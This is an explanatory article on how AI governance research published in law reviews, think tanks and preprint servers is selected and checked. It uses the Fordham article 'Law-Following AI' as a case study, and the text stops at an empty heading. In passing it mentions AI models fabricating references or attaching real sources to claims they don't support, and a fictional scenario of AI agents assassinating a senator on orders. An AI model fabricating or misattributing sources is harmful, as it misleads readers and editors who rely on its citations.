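# Quality control for AI governance research published outside peer review

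## AI governance research and the places it is published

AI governance research is the study of the laws, rules, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Lawyers write much of it, alongside economists, political scientists, computer scientists and philosophers. The field is young and loosely defined. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review of research on the most capable present and future systems, draws on journal articles, reports, books and web forums. Its author estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the work, partly because much important research in the field remains unpublished.

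Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by independent experts before a journal or conference accepts it. Law reviews, think tanks and preprint servers publish much AI governance research without peer review. Most of these documents have passed some check, but outlets differ in which check they use and whether it suits the document's claims. Both can vary even between items on the same website.

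### Four kinds of claim

*Advanced AI governance* sorts the field by purpose, into work that clarifies problems, work that identifies options and work that prescribes policy. Someone checking whether a document is right needs to sort its claims instead by what would show them to be wrong.

Some claims are about what the law says. The *Research* page of LawAI, an institute for law and AI policy, lists a February 2026 commentary called "What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic". The Act gives the US president powers over private industry for national defence, and Anthropic is an AI developer. A lawyer is the right person to check claims like these because they depend on the statute, the cases and past practice, and a lawyer can look for a missed ruling or a later amendment.

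Empirical claims need a reviewer trained in statistics. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and information requests related to AI. They found that, at equal length, comments from civil society groups carried 2.3 times as many citations as comments from businesses. A statistician would ask about the 10,452 short comments the study excluded, most of them from individuals, and about how well its AI model extracted citations (it found between 81% and 90% of those that human annotators had marked). The study also found that university comments had twice the odds of business comments of citing the commenter's own work. A lawyer could easily misread this result, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs compared. Tran and colleagues report the result both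 before and after the correction, but not every author does this. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that weak standards for repeating and confirming AI studies weaken policymakers' ability to make meaningful rules.

Other claims are predictions. Many researchers try to estimate when AI will reach some transformative level, and *Advanced AI governance* lists one line of argument based on interest rates. It holds that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich soon, or to kill them, they would save less and real interest rates would rise. Rates are not high enough, so investors must not expect transformative AI soon. The inference holds only if markets price such expectations efficiently. A forecaster is the right person to question that assumption, compare the estimate with those from other methods, and check whether the prediction has a date and an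 outcome definite enough to score.

The rest are claims about what should be done. One example on LawAI's list is "Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms: The Case for Strict Liability at the AI Frontier", from April 2026. Strict liability obliges a company to pay for harm it causes even when nobody proves carelessness. A policy practitioner, someone who has drafted or enforced rules, can say whether a legislature might pass such a rule, whether courts could apply it and how companies would try to avoid it. A recommendation also depends on values, and a reviewer can do little more about those than check that the author has stated them.

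Most documents mix the four. Anyone arguing for strict liability has to say what tort law now allows, how dangerous the systems are and how developers would respond to the new rule. An expert in tort law can approve the legal part and have nothing useful to say about the rest.

### The outlets

A law review is a journal of legal scholarship. In the United States, law students usually run it, choosing and editing the articles. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Law Student Publication Guide* (2025) reports that the ten top-ranked US law journals of 2023 were all student-edited, and that journals run wholly or partly by faculty are more common in Canada. Selection procedures vary. According to the University of Pittsburgh Law Review's *Review Process*, at least two editors read every submission, and many pieces go on to a committee vote, a preemption check (a search for earlier work that makes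 the same argument) and a vote of the editorial board. Some reviews guard against letterhead bias, which means favouring a manuscript because of its author's institution or reputation. At Stanford Law Review, voting editors don't see authors' names until the final vote, according to its *Article Submissions*. Once a law review has accepted an article, its staff do a cite-check, confirming line by line that each footnote exists, is in the right form and supports its sentence.

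A think tank is a research organisation that writes for policymakers, and its reports are policy studies published under its own name and review rules. These reports are part of the grey literature, which consists of reports, briefs and working papers published outside journals and academic presses. No outside body sets a minimum standard of review, so one report may have gone to several outside experts and another only to the author's manager. Readers also can't tell from the format how a publication was reviewed, since an institute like LawAI lists research articles, commentaries, books and workshop proceedings together.

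A preprint is a paper posted publicly before, or without, peer review. The most important preprint servers for AI governance are arXiv, strong in computer science; SSRN, owned by the publisher Elsevier and popular with lawyers and economists; and SocArXiv, for the social sciences. These servers moderate submissions, briefly screening them for topic, form and minimum standard without testing whether the findings are right. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, says that moderators "are not referees" and that a typical day may involve screening 10 papers in about 10 minutes. SSRN uses "qualified classifiers", as described in *Authors and Researchers*, its page for contributors. arXiv received over 30,000 submissions in March 2026, according to Physics Today. In October 2025, it stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not already been peer reviewed,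 as *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) notes.

At a peer-reviewed journal, an editor sends the manuscript to independent experts, usually two or three, and decides whether to publish it based on their advice. Reviewers often disagree, and researchers who study the process measure inter-reviewer agreement, which is how much more often two reviewers of the same manuscript agree than they would by chance. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) reports that the wait can run from six months to two years, citing a 2013 study of scholarly journals. Conferences, which count as full publication in computer science, follow the same procedure to a fixed deadline.

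Submission fees vary by venue. Scholastica charges $7.35 for each law review an author submits to through its platform (*How much do submissions cost?*), and the author's institution commonly pays (*What billing options are available for my journal?*). Posting on arXiv is free (*Submission Guidelines*). Peer-reviewed journals differ even within one discipline. Fourie's *The Price of Submission* found that 113 of 500 economics journals charged a submission fee in July 2026, including 68% of the top 50.

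The table compares the outlets. The times for law reviews come from Scholastica's *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026), which covers 747 law reviews. The times for preprints come from arXiv's guidelines, SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy* and SSRN's help page *How long does SSRN's review process take?*.

| Outlet | Who decides | What they check | How long it takes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
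| Student-edited law review | Student editors, by vote | Interest, novelty and presentation before acceptance; footnotes after it | On average 19 days to an acceptance, 47 to a rejection (2025) | Author's institution, commonly, through submission fees |
| Think tank | The organisation itself | Whatever its own rules require | No common timetable | The organisation and its funders |
| Preprint server | Volunteer moderators or staff | Topic, form, minimum scholarly standard | Often the same evening at arXiv; a target of 3 days at SocArXiv; up to 10 business days at SSRN | Free to authors at arXiv, which lives on donors and member institutions |
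| Peer-reviewed journal | Editor, advised by independent experts | Method, reasoning, originality | Six months to two years | Subscribers or authors; reviewers usually work unpaid |
| Peer-reviewed conference | Programme chairs, advised by independent experts | Method, reasoning, originality | Months, against a fixed deadline | Attendees and sponsors; reviewers usually work unpaid |

### Why authors publish outside peer review

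Authors most readily give speed as their reason for publishing outside peer review, and some evidence supports this. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) calculated how old the newest model in each of 40 empirical studies of generative AI was on the day the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Iacono picked the studies by hand for variety, so the numbers describe only those 40. Preprints can also report old evidence. In three of them, all posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were about 455 to 722 days old.

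Conferences publish research faster than most journals, but still with a delay. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed conference paper from June 2024, reviewed research on the harms of large general-purpose models. Its database search covered papers up to July 2023. That eleven-month gap is long for a claim about what AI systems can do, but it hardly matters for a reading of a statute that hasn't been amended.

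Legal scholars have a further reason, which is that law reviews select articles differently. An author sends one manuscript to many law reviews at once, waits for an offer, and then uses it to ask preferred reviews for a quick decision. According to Scholastica, law reviews in the top 50 to 100 typically give the author about a week to accept an offer, and lower-ranked ones give up to two. Few outside experts could referee a 20,000-word article in that time. Stanford Law Review says it does use peer review, but in a form "amenable to the typical law review selection timeframes". Peer-reviewed journals forbid simultaneous submission, so a legal scholar who submits to one must keep the article away from every law review until the journal decides. There is little professional reward for doing so, because students run all the most prestigious American law journals.

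Researchers who write for policymakers also have reasons to publish outside peer review. A US agency that proposes a rule must invite comments and consider them before finalizing it. A study held back for peer review until after the comment period closes comes too late to help the agency. Readers in government may also lack journal subscriptions. Preprints made up 41.9% of the research citations in Tran and colleagues' sample, and they suggest open access as one explanation. Suh and colleagues point out that AI developers use preprints to shape public narratives and attract talent as well as to share results.

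Academic authors also cite preprints more than they used to. Suh and colleagues searched a database of scholarly publications for the words "AI" and "policy" and found that the share of US papers citing at least one arXiv preprint rose from 2.8% in 2015 to 50.4% in 2023, then fell to 37.8% in 2024. The search probably included technical papers, because "policy" is also a machine-learning term for the rule by which a system picks its actions, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall rise.

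Some work has no obvious journal. LawAI's list for February 2026 includes "How to Count AIs: Individuation and Liability for AI Agents", which applies a question from metaphysics (what makes something one thing and not two) to the law on who pays for damage. A philosophy editor might find it too legal, and a computer science editor might not know whom to ask for a review. Think tanks and preprint servers have fewer restrictions on discipline, although arXiv rejects papers that fit none of its categories. It is unclear how many authors give up on journals for this reason.

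### What "vetted" can mean

People who vouch for an unreviewed document often call it "vetted". They may mean that someone selected it, edited it, or checked its facts, or that an expert judged whether its argument and evidence were sound. A document can have had any one of these checks without the others.

Selection means that somebody preferred a manuscript to its rivals, but the reasons may have little to do with whether it is right. Law review editors have repeatedly told Scholastica that they will often take a good paper with perfect citations over a stellar one with messy citations, because it means less work. Law reviews on Scholastica's platform issued one acceptance for every 14 rejections in 2025. This ratio can overstate how hard it is to get a manuscript published, because it counts decisions, and a manuscript sent to thirty reviews can receive thirty of them.

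Editing improves a text, but the author still decides what it claims. The University of Chicago Law Review's *Submissions to The Law Review* promises a marked-up manuscript with substantive comments and questions. It describes the changes as "reasoned suggestions, not editorial edicts", so an author can decline them all, even if the author is wrong about the facts.

Law reviews are good at fact-checking. A careful cite-check will catch a misquotation, and it should catch a fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist and is often generated by an AI model. However, staff only confirm that a cited study supports the sentence citing it and do not assess the quality of the study.

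Peer review is meant to provide expert judgement, but the term is sometimes used for checks that don't. Pittsburgh's list of steps includes "editor staff peer review", which is a reading by the law review's own staff. arXiv's moderators are subject experts, but they spend a minute on each paper, which is too little time to judge its results. Expert judgement can also come through post-publication review, in which specialists criticise, score or correct a work that is already public.

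Law reviews typically select, edit and cite-check articles without having a specialist in the subject evaluate them. Journals usually do have a specialist evaluate articles, but quite possibly nobody looks up each reference. Where a preprint or think tank report appeared tells readers very little about how it was checked, so they have to find out who reviewed that particular document and what those reviewers were asked to look for.

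## Judging a law review article by how it was chosen and checked

Law reviews rarely have a specialist evaluate an article, and how much that matters depends on what the article claims. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a 73-page article in the Fordham Law Review, makes both legal and technical claims. It argues that developers should design AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer work as well as a human expert, to refuse illegal orders in high-stakes settings such as government, and that the law should place duties on the agents themselves.

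The legal argument made by O'Keefe and colleagues depends on whether something can owe duties without having the rights of a legal person. Their technical argument is about what AI systems can do. Many earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code before a machine could obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language, and that AI will do so fairly reliably by the time fully capable agents are in wide use. If they are wrong, an agent would have to ask a human lawyer about every legal question, which they concede would make their proposal much less attractive.

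### Submission

Most authors submit through Scholastica's platform. The busiest opening dates are 1 February and 1 August, and Scholastica reports that just over half of the submissions in 2025 arrived in the six weeks after these dates. In spring 2025 the George Washington Law Review had more than 2,500 submissions for eight places. The readers are also studying for a degree, and to read every submission in full they would have to get through about 54 million words, assuming Scholastica's median length of 21,656 words.

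Nothing at this stage tests the article. Rejections also leave no trace, so an author can send the same manuscript to a forty-first law review after forty have turned it down. Some law review will probably publish it. One law professor's rough estimate is that American law reviews have room for about 5,600 articles a year and that authors write about 5,000. The fact that some law review published an article is therefore very weak evidence of its quality. Publication in a leading law review means that editors preferred the article to hundreds of others, so their selection criteria matter.

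### Screening by students

Articles are screened by students in the second or third year of a three-year American law degree. The best evidence on how they choose is *The Law Review Article Selection Process* (2008), a survey by Nance and Steinberg, both former articles editors. They wrote to about 400 student-edited journals and received 191 responses from 163 journals, all from people who had authority to make publication offers in the 2005–06 school year. Each rated how much each of 57 facts about an article or its author would influence an offer, from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). The table gives the average ratings most relevant to AI governance research.

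| Fact about the article or author | Average influence on an offer |
|---|---|
| The author is highly influential in the field | +2.53 |
| The article fills a gap in the literature | +2.22 |
| The topic would interest the general legal public | +2.17 |
| The author works at a highly ranked law school | +1.82 |
| The topic was in the news in the past year | +1.73 |
| The author has a graduate degree in a non-legal field | +0.43 |
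| The author is a practitioner | +0.18 |
| The author has no law degree | −1.52 |
| Many citations lack page numbers | −1.57 |
| The article contains numerous typographical and grammatical errors | −2.24 |

These preferences suit AI governance badly. Editors penalize a computer scientist who writes about AI regulation for lacking a law degree more than they reward a lawyer for having a doctorate in computer science. A quarter of the editors counted being a practitioner against an author, which would disadvantage a regulator who had spent years enforcing the rules in question.

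Nance and Steinberg conclude that editors want famous authors mainly because other scholars will read and cite them, which raises the journal's standing. If editors treated fame as a sign of quality, obscurity should count heavily against an author, but working at a poorly ranked law school averaged only −0.50. Yet when the same editors ranked seven general criteria, they put the author's notability last and the persuasiveness of the arguments second. Perhaps they rely on reputation when they can't judge an argument themselves. They may also have given the answer they thought they should.

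The survey is twenty years old and relies on what editors said about themselves. It had no item on research methods or the accuracy of evidence, so it doesn't show how much weight editors give to either.

Screening should catch careless writing, and it can catch a weak legal argument. Richard Posner, a federal judge and one of the system's best-known critics, accepted that law students are competent to select articles that analyse legal doctrine, because they are trained in it, but doubted that they could judge work that draws on other disciplines. *Law-Following AI* combines doctrinal analysis with work from other disciplines. A good third-year student can test its claim that rights and duties are separable, and knows enough about corporations and legal persons to look for counterexamples, but probably can't say whether an AI system's score on a test of legal reasoning predicts how it would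 behave when a superior gives it an illegal order.

Students can miss unoriginal work too. Only 48.6% of the editors said their journal always ran a preemption check before making an offer, and 16% said it never did. Even a thorough check may miss earlier work on AI, which may be in a computer science conference or on a web forum where a law student wouldn't think to look.

### The committee, the offer and the request to expedite

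Articles that pass the first reading usually go to a committee. At the journals in Nance and Steinberg's survey, an average of 3.5 editors read an article before the journal made an offer and 2.75 had to agree, though about a quarter of respondents could make an offer alone. Some journals are more demanding, such as Stanford Law Review, where the whole articles committee reviews every piece it accepts.

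More readers will catch more gaps in the reasoning, but if they are all law students, they will have the same blind spots. Professors could help, and editors seem to know this, because they counted it in an article's favor (+1.40) when the author's peers at the editors' own law school had reviewed it. Yet 47.5% of editors said they never asked a faculty member to read an article before making an offer, and only 8.8% said they always did. A few law reviews have since arranged for expert referees.

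Once authors have an offer from one law review, they can ask higher-ranked ones to expedite their decisions. These requests put a deadline on the readers who have the most submissions. They also let another journal's judgement influence the decision: editors at the top 25 journals rated an existing offer from a highly ranked review at +1.54, compared with an average of +0.84 across all journals. An article can therefore climb the rankings partly because other students liked it, without anyone learning more about whether it is right. Stanford Law Review recommends that authors who want to publish there submit only to it for at least ten days before trying other journals, because its review is too thorough for quick acceptances.

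### Famous schools and home faculty

The most common complaint about law reviews is letterhead bias. Thomson's *Letterhead Bias and the Demographics of Elite Journal Publications* audited every full-length article in the ordinary issues of the top 50 law reviews from 2014 to 2018, a total of 4,593 articles by 5,791 authors. It compared each journal's rank with the rank of the law schools where its authors worked. Higher-ranked journals tended to publish authors from higher-ranked schools, and this tendency was strongest at the top. Authors based overseas had a particularly low chance of being published, which is a loss for AI governance because one of the field's most important statutes is the EU's AI Act.

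The pattern that Thomson calls statistical evidence of letterhead bias would look much the same without any such bias. Highly ranked schools try to hire the people who write the best articles, and an author with offers from several journals usually accepts the one from the most prestigious. Thomson counted only published articles, so he couldn't compare authors' success rates.

Blind review can help separate the two explanations. If editors favour famous schools, journals that hide authors' names should publish more people from lesser-known schools. A business law professor tested this by comparing over 500 authors at the five flagship law reviews that reviewed anonymously in 2021 and at the non-blind journals ranked closest to them. The average author's school ranked 55.2 at the blind law reviews of UC Irvine and the University of Washington and 54.2 at their non-blind neighbours, which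 is practically the same. The other three blind journals, those of Harvard, Stanford and Yale, published authors from higher-ranked schools than the next three journals did (17.4 against 23.5), but as the top three journals they would attract such authors anyway.

That leaves only two blind law reviews as evidence, too few to show that the system is unbiased. Editors in Nance and Steinberg's survey said that an author's employer influenced them. The nearest thing to an experiment is a 1999 anecdote about a professor who sent out the same article on two letterheads. The copies on University of Chicago letterhead brought offers from Penn and Northwestern, while those on Chicago-Kent letterhead brought one from Arizona. Letterhead bias very likely exists, but nobody has a good estimate of its size. *Inefficiency and inequity of the law review submission system* (Topaz, 2026) simulated the market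 and found that when editors rely on credentials, authors from prestigious institutions get markedly better placements for articles of comparable quality, even if a central system matches articles to journals. The simulation shows the effect of relying on credentials but doesn't measure how common that is.

Expert referees don't remove the problem either. CU Boulder's *Want to get published in a top-tier journal?* (2026) reports that scientists at prestigious universities are more than three times as likely as those at lesser-known ones to get into top-tier journals.

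Someone judging an article should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a professor at a famous law school publishes in a famous law review, the school's reputation may have helped the article get accepted, so the job and the placement together are weaker evidence of quality than they seem.

The evidence is stronger that law reviews favour professors at their own school. *Editorial Bias in Legal Academia* (Yoon, 2013) examined over 25,000 articles from nearly 200 general law reviews. With few exceptions, the reviews published more articles by professors at their own law school than by professors at any other. Other scholars cited these in-house articles less often than articles by outsiders in the same journals. The gap appeared among reviews of every rank and was widest among the higher-ranked ones.

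Yoon found that the articles professors publish in their own school's law review tend to be their less-cited ones. Student editors might be doing their teachers a favour, or professors might be sending their weaker articles to the journal most likely to take them. Either way, an article deserves extra care when its author teaches at the school that publishes the journal. *Law-Following AI* has four authors, none of whom works at Fordham.

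### Political sympathies

AI regulation divides people politically, so it matters whether editors favour authors who share their views. *Political Ideology and the Law Review Selection Process* (Chilton, Masur and Rozema, 2020) compares the politics of student editors at 15 top law reviews from 1990 to 2005 with those of the authors they accepted. Boards with more conservative editors accepted a larger share of articles by conservative authors.

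Law review editors may tend to pick articles by like-minded authors out of favouritism, or because they are better at judging articles whose outlook they share. Favouritism would lead them to accept weaker articles from political allies, which should then attract fewer citations, whereas better judgement should lead to more. In an earlier version of the study, described in ABA Journal's *Does ideology influence editors' law review picks?*, articles by like-minded authors attracted more citations. The published article also concludes that skill drives the pattern.

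The earlier version, Chilton, Masur and Rozema's working paper *Political Discrimination in the Law Review Selection Process*, estimated that a law review would accept about 29% more articles by conservatives under its most conservative board than under its most liberal one. That estimate calls for caution because the University of Chicago's paper series now lists the paper as withdrawn, and because the researchers inferred people's politics from their campaign donations, an imperfect measure.

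Chilton told the ABA Journal that replacing students with professors might make political bias worse. Students often don't know an author's politics and so judge the argument, whereas professors know one another's views and may have a stake in the dispute. The study didn't test this, but it is plausible for AI governance, where there are few specialists and many have taken public positions on regulation.

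### What citation counts can show

Yoon, Chilton's team and the journal rankings that Thomson relied on all use citations to measure quality. Citations are a useful measure of whether other scholars found an article worth mentioning. Comparing articles within a single journal, as Yoon did, also removes much of the advantage of appearing somewhere prominent.

Citation counts can't show that an article is correct. Scholars cite work to disagree with it, or because it summarises the background conveniently, or because everyone else has cited it. A famous author in a famous journal will collect more citations than an unknown one with the same argument. An article on constitutional law also has far more potential citers than one on testing AI models. And since editors choose articles partly for the citations they expect, a high count may only confirm that they predicted citations well.

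The delay in citation counts is a further problem for AI governance. A law review article can take more than a year to go from acceptance to print, and the articles that cite it go through the same process. By the time a citation count is informative, the AI systems the article describes may be several generations old.

### The cite-check

In a cite-check, which most journals in other fields don't do, law review staff obtain each source and find the passage the author relies on. As a result, most of the web citations in *Law-Following AI* link to a permanent archived copy, and sources that the editors couldn't archive publicly are "on file with the Fordham Law Review". Readers can open an archived copy to see what the authors saw, even if the original page has changed.

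Cite-checkers miss some errors. Footnote 13 of the article credits a report to Tom Davidson, and footnote 20 calls him Tom Davison. Slips like that are harmless, but a cite-check isn't designed to find most of the errors that matter in technical claims.

In footnote 13, O'Keefe and colleagues show how fast AI is improving at programming by comparing two results on SWE-bench, a test that asks AI systems to fix real problems in open-source software. The best model in the original SWE-bench paper solved 1.9% of the problems, and by March 2025 the leading system solved 64.6%. Both numbers are in the sources, so the footnote would pass a check against them. But the higher score comes from a different version of the test, from which people had removed problems that were unclear or unfairly graded. O'Keefe and colleagues do mention that this version is "human-validated", but a reader without technical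 training could easily assume the two scores are directly comparable. Their conclusion still holds, because programming ability was rising very fast, but part of the jump comes from the change of test.

O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4, already two years old when they wrote, applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time on a test called LegalBench but scored only 59.2% on recalling them. A cite-checker can confirm both figures. Someone who studies AI evaluation would also ask how lawyers score on the same questions and whether knowing the law makes a system likely to obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench has no human baseline and that it is unclear how well deployed systems follow the law. Much of their technical evidence comes from preprints, which the footnotes label "unpublished manuscript", so experts had often not reviewed it before it reached the law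 review either.

A footnote can also be correct when written but out of date by publication. In one footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues describe the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the current one and quote its definition of "lawlessness". The final code came out in July 2025, two months before the article, so anyone who wants to rely on the passage has to look up the final text.

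Claims without a footnote escape the check altogether, and so does any research that the author left out.

### Expert readers outside the journal

Law professors circulate drafts as a substitute for peer review. The first footnote of *Law-Following AI* thanks 19 people by name, along with participants in a discussion at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Several of the 19, including Stephen Casper and Dan Hendrycks, are technical AI researchers, so it is reassuring that people who could have spotted a serious technical mistake had the opportunity. But this is limited evidence, because authors pick these readers themselves and the footnote doesn't show what each of them read, what they objected to or whether the authors changed anything.

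The draft was also public for months before the journal version. O'Keefe and colleagues dated their SSRN version 2 May 2025. That August, more than forty scholars met in Cambridge for a workshop on the idea, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. The institute (LawAI) hosted the workshop to encourage further research, and three of the article's four authors work there, so the event was not an independent test.

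An independent response appeared in September, the same month as the article. In the preprint *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility. She finds a precedent in comparative law that American student editors were very unlikely to know about: Spain recognises certain "entities without legal personality". A published reply by someone with no connection to the authors is often the most useful thing a reader can find, though this one had not been peer reviewed either.

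### The case for student editors

Much criticism of student editors is unfair, including the common complaint that they chase fashionable topics. Most editors in Nance and Steinberg's survey said it made little or no difference if many people were writing on a subject, and more of the rest counted it against an article than in its favour. They liked controversial topics (+1.32) and articles that explain enough background for a newcomer (+1.80). Explaining the background makes articles longer, but it is valuable in a field where lawyers and engineers need to read each other's work.

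Law reviews also publish work that would be hard to place elsewhere. *Law-Following AI* combines a theory of legal duties, two fictional scenarios (in one, AI agents assassinate a senator on the president's orders), a survey of industry practice and a research agenda. A referee from any one discipline might have told the authors to cut the parts outside that discipline.

The best law reviews also have rules that many journals could usefully copy. Stanford Law Review requires authors of empirical work to archive their datasets and publishes the data on its website, with narrow exceptions for confidentiality. It won't publish an article if an outside organisation paid the author taxable income for it beyond the costs of the project. Anonymous review is also spreading a little. Thomson named NYU Law Review as one of the three worst for publishing its own faculty, and its *For Authors* now asks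 for manuscripts without names or affiliations. Many others still want to know who the author is. For example, in *Open for Submissions*, the SMU Law Review's call for 2027 articles, Fournet asks authors for a CV.

### Articles written with AI

AI models make it much quicker to draft a law review article. The law professor who estimated the number of places also forecast that submissions would rise from about 5,000 articles a year to about 8,000, mostly because professors who already publish would write more. The professor assumes that the most productive quarter will go from two articles a year to three, and the middle half from one every two years to one a year. These are guesses, and the forecast has no date, but there are early signs that submissions are rising. The editors of one law and technology journal received 75% more submissions in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and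 they now reject 96% without sending them to reviewers. If American law reviews see a similar increase, editors will have even less time for each article and more reason to judge it by the author's name.

Law reviews are already publishing some AI-written text. Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, ran recent articles from top law reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026) quotes his results. Pangram flagged some AI-written text in 9 of 273 articles from 2025 (3.3%) and 25 of 165 from 2026 (15.2%). Only nine of the 2026 articles had more than 5% of their words flagged, though one had nearly two-thirds flagged. Pangram flagged little text in footnotes.

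Law reviews seem to be behind the sciences in this. NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that a study using the same detector found AI-written passages in 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025.

Pangram rarely seems to mistake purely human writing for AI. In the biomedical study, it classified all 1,000 papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as human-written. It does much worse with mixed cases. A law professor who writes anonymously for the legal news site Above the Law quotes research in which Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of texts that AI had only lightly edited, and more than 96% of disguised AI rewrites escaped detection. Nyarko's 25 articles may therefore include some whose authors only used AI to polish their prose, and leave out others whose authors disguised their use of AI. The rise is too steep to dismiss, but the exact share is uncertain.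 The columnist also objects that some law reviews may be rejecting articles because a detector flagged them, without telling authors or letting them appeal.

AI-written text changes what a cite-checker has to look for. A human author has usually read at least part of a cited source, but an AI model can attach a real source to a claim that the source doesn't support. Two commentators in ABA Journal's *AI takes on starring role in 4 articles published by law journal* advise editors to find the specific language in the source that backs each proposition. Good cite-checkers already did this, but skipping this step is now much riskier.

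Law reviews have started to write rules on authors' use of AI. Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* requires authors to disclose any use of AI that significantly affected the article's substance, originality or reliability. This covers generating arguments, drafting large sections and doing empirical analysis, but not copy-editing or help with finding sources. Readers can see the disclosure in a footnote, and the law review can withdraw its acceptance of an article that cites invented sources. The California Law Review's *AI Author Policy* (2026) has required every accepted author to sign an agreement on AI use and disclosure since January 2026.

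The NYU Law Review (2026) is stricter. Under its August policy, authors should disclose AI use whenever they are unsure whether they need to, and this includes research tasks such as summarising cases or deliberately using a chatbot as a search engine. If editors find an invented source before acceptance, they disqualify the article after giving the author a chance to respond. All these policies depend largely on authors being honest, so the absence of a disclosure doesn't prove that the author worked without AI. When there is a disclosure, readers can use it to decide what to check more closely.

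### Questions to ask of a law review article

- Which claims does the conclusion depend on, and are they about the law or about AI? Student editing offers some assurance on legal reasoning and very little on technical evidence.
- Does the first footnote thank anyone with the right technical expertise? If a decision depends on the article, it is worth emailing one of them to ask what they thought.
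- Does the law review hide authors' names from its editors, or use expert referees? Its submissions page will usually say.
- Does any author teach at the law school that publishes the journal?
- Who employed the authors and paid for the work, and would they gain from the recommendation?
- What is the newest AI system in the footnotes, and the newest law? The "last visited" dates show roughly when the authors stopped updating.
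- What did the source behind each important technical claim measure? Open the archived copy and check the test, the model and the comparison, as well as the number.
- If the article reports data, can other people download it?
- Does the article disclose any use of AI, and do the passages it affects match their sources?
- Has anyone unconnected with the authors published a reply?

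## Judging a preprint by what the server checked

*Law-Following AI* cites preprints in its technical footnotes. If a paper is on arXiv or SSRN, its author met the server's entry conditions and nobody there objected. How much a reader can infer from that depends on the conditions, which both servers have tightened since AI models made papers easy to write.

### Getting onto arXiv

Anyone submitting to an arXiv subject category for the first time needs an endorsement from an established author in the field. Until January 2026, an email address at a reputable university or research institution was enough. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, describes the change as an attempt to stop a rising number of fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026).

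An endorsement is weak evidence about a paper. arXiv asks endorsers to confirm that the work suits the subject area and that the author knows the basic facts of the field. It doesn't expect them to read the paper in detail or verify the results, and an endorser who knows the author personally doesn't have to see the paper.

The submission then goes to the moderators. If it looks acceptable, they do nothing and arXiv posts it, as *Volunteer Moderators* explains. Moderators can decline a paper that lacks originality or contains falsified material, and they can move it to another category. They don't give authors feedback, so moderation doesn't improve a paper the way editing might.

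arXiv lets authors use AI but requires them to report significant use and holds them responsible for every error. Since May 2026, it has threatened a one-year ban where there is "incontrovertible evidence" that an author didn't check an AI model's output. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include fabricated references and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). It will mostly catch careless authors, since a careful one can delete the leftovers and still submit a bad argument.

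### Getting onto SSRN

SSRN doesn't use endorsers. Authors register for a free account and provide an abstract, their affiliations and valid email addresses. Staff may also confirm authors' identities and look into competing interests, and *How long does SSRN's review process take?* lists both checks as reasons for delay.

SSRN's research integrity team looks for plagiarism, false claims of authorship, undisclosed AI use, improper citation and possibly falsified data, according to *How has research integrity impacted preprints on SSRN?*. Plagiarism is much easier to find than falsified data, because software can compare a text with earlier publications, but invented survey responses may look normal to someone who has only the PDF.

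SSRN also distributes papers in "eJournals", which a reader could easily mistake for journals. *Is SSRN a publisher?* points out that appearing in one doesn't make a paper accepted or published. Some papers on SSRN have been published elsewhere, however. SSRN still takes most published work in law and economics but no longer posts finished, peer-reviewed studies in computer science, according to *Can I submit a previously published paper to SSRN?* A legal article there may therefore be a first draft or a copy of the final version, and the reader has to look for a journal citation to find out.

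### Reading versions and withdrawal notices

arXiv keeps every public version of a paper and shows the newest one by default. If a policy report cited the first version in March and the author replaced it in August, a reader who follows the link may not find the claim. The submission history gives the date of each version, so it is usually possible to work out which one the report's authors saw. Anyone citing a preprint should include the version number.

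A new version may go well beyond corrections. *Submission Version Availability* allows the title and the list of authors to change. It also tells authors who split a long paper to replace the original with one of the shorter papers and post the rest separately, so a passage missing from the new version may have moved to another paper. Authors can explain such changes in the comments field.

Authors can also add a reference to the journal that published the work. If a preprint has no such reference, searching for the title is still worthwhile, because the author may have forgotten to add one. If the work has been published, the journal article is the version to read and cite, because referees may have made the author remove the claim the reader wants to use, and an old preprint would still contain it.

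Withdrawing a paper from arXiv creates a new version that has no download link and states who withdrew the paper and why. According to *Withdrawing an article*, the earlier versions stay online in full, under a banner warning that the current version has been withdrawn. A PDF saved before the withdrawal carries no warning, so it is best to check the listing before relying on a saved copy.

The stated reason for a withdrawal matters because many withdrawals are harmless, such as when an author merges two papers and withdraws one. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected over 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv up to September 2024, well under 1% of its total, and sorted the reasons into ten kinds, from critical errors to policy violations. Papers that haven't been withdrawn aren't necessarily sound, since an author who learns of an error can leave the paper up.

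### How much changes before publication

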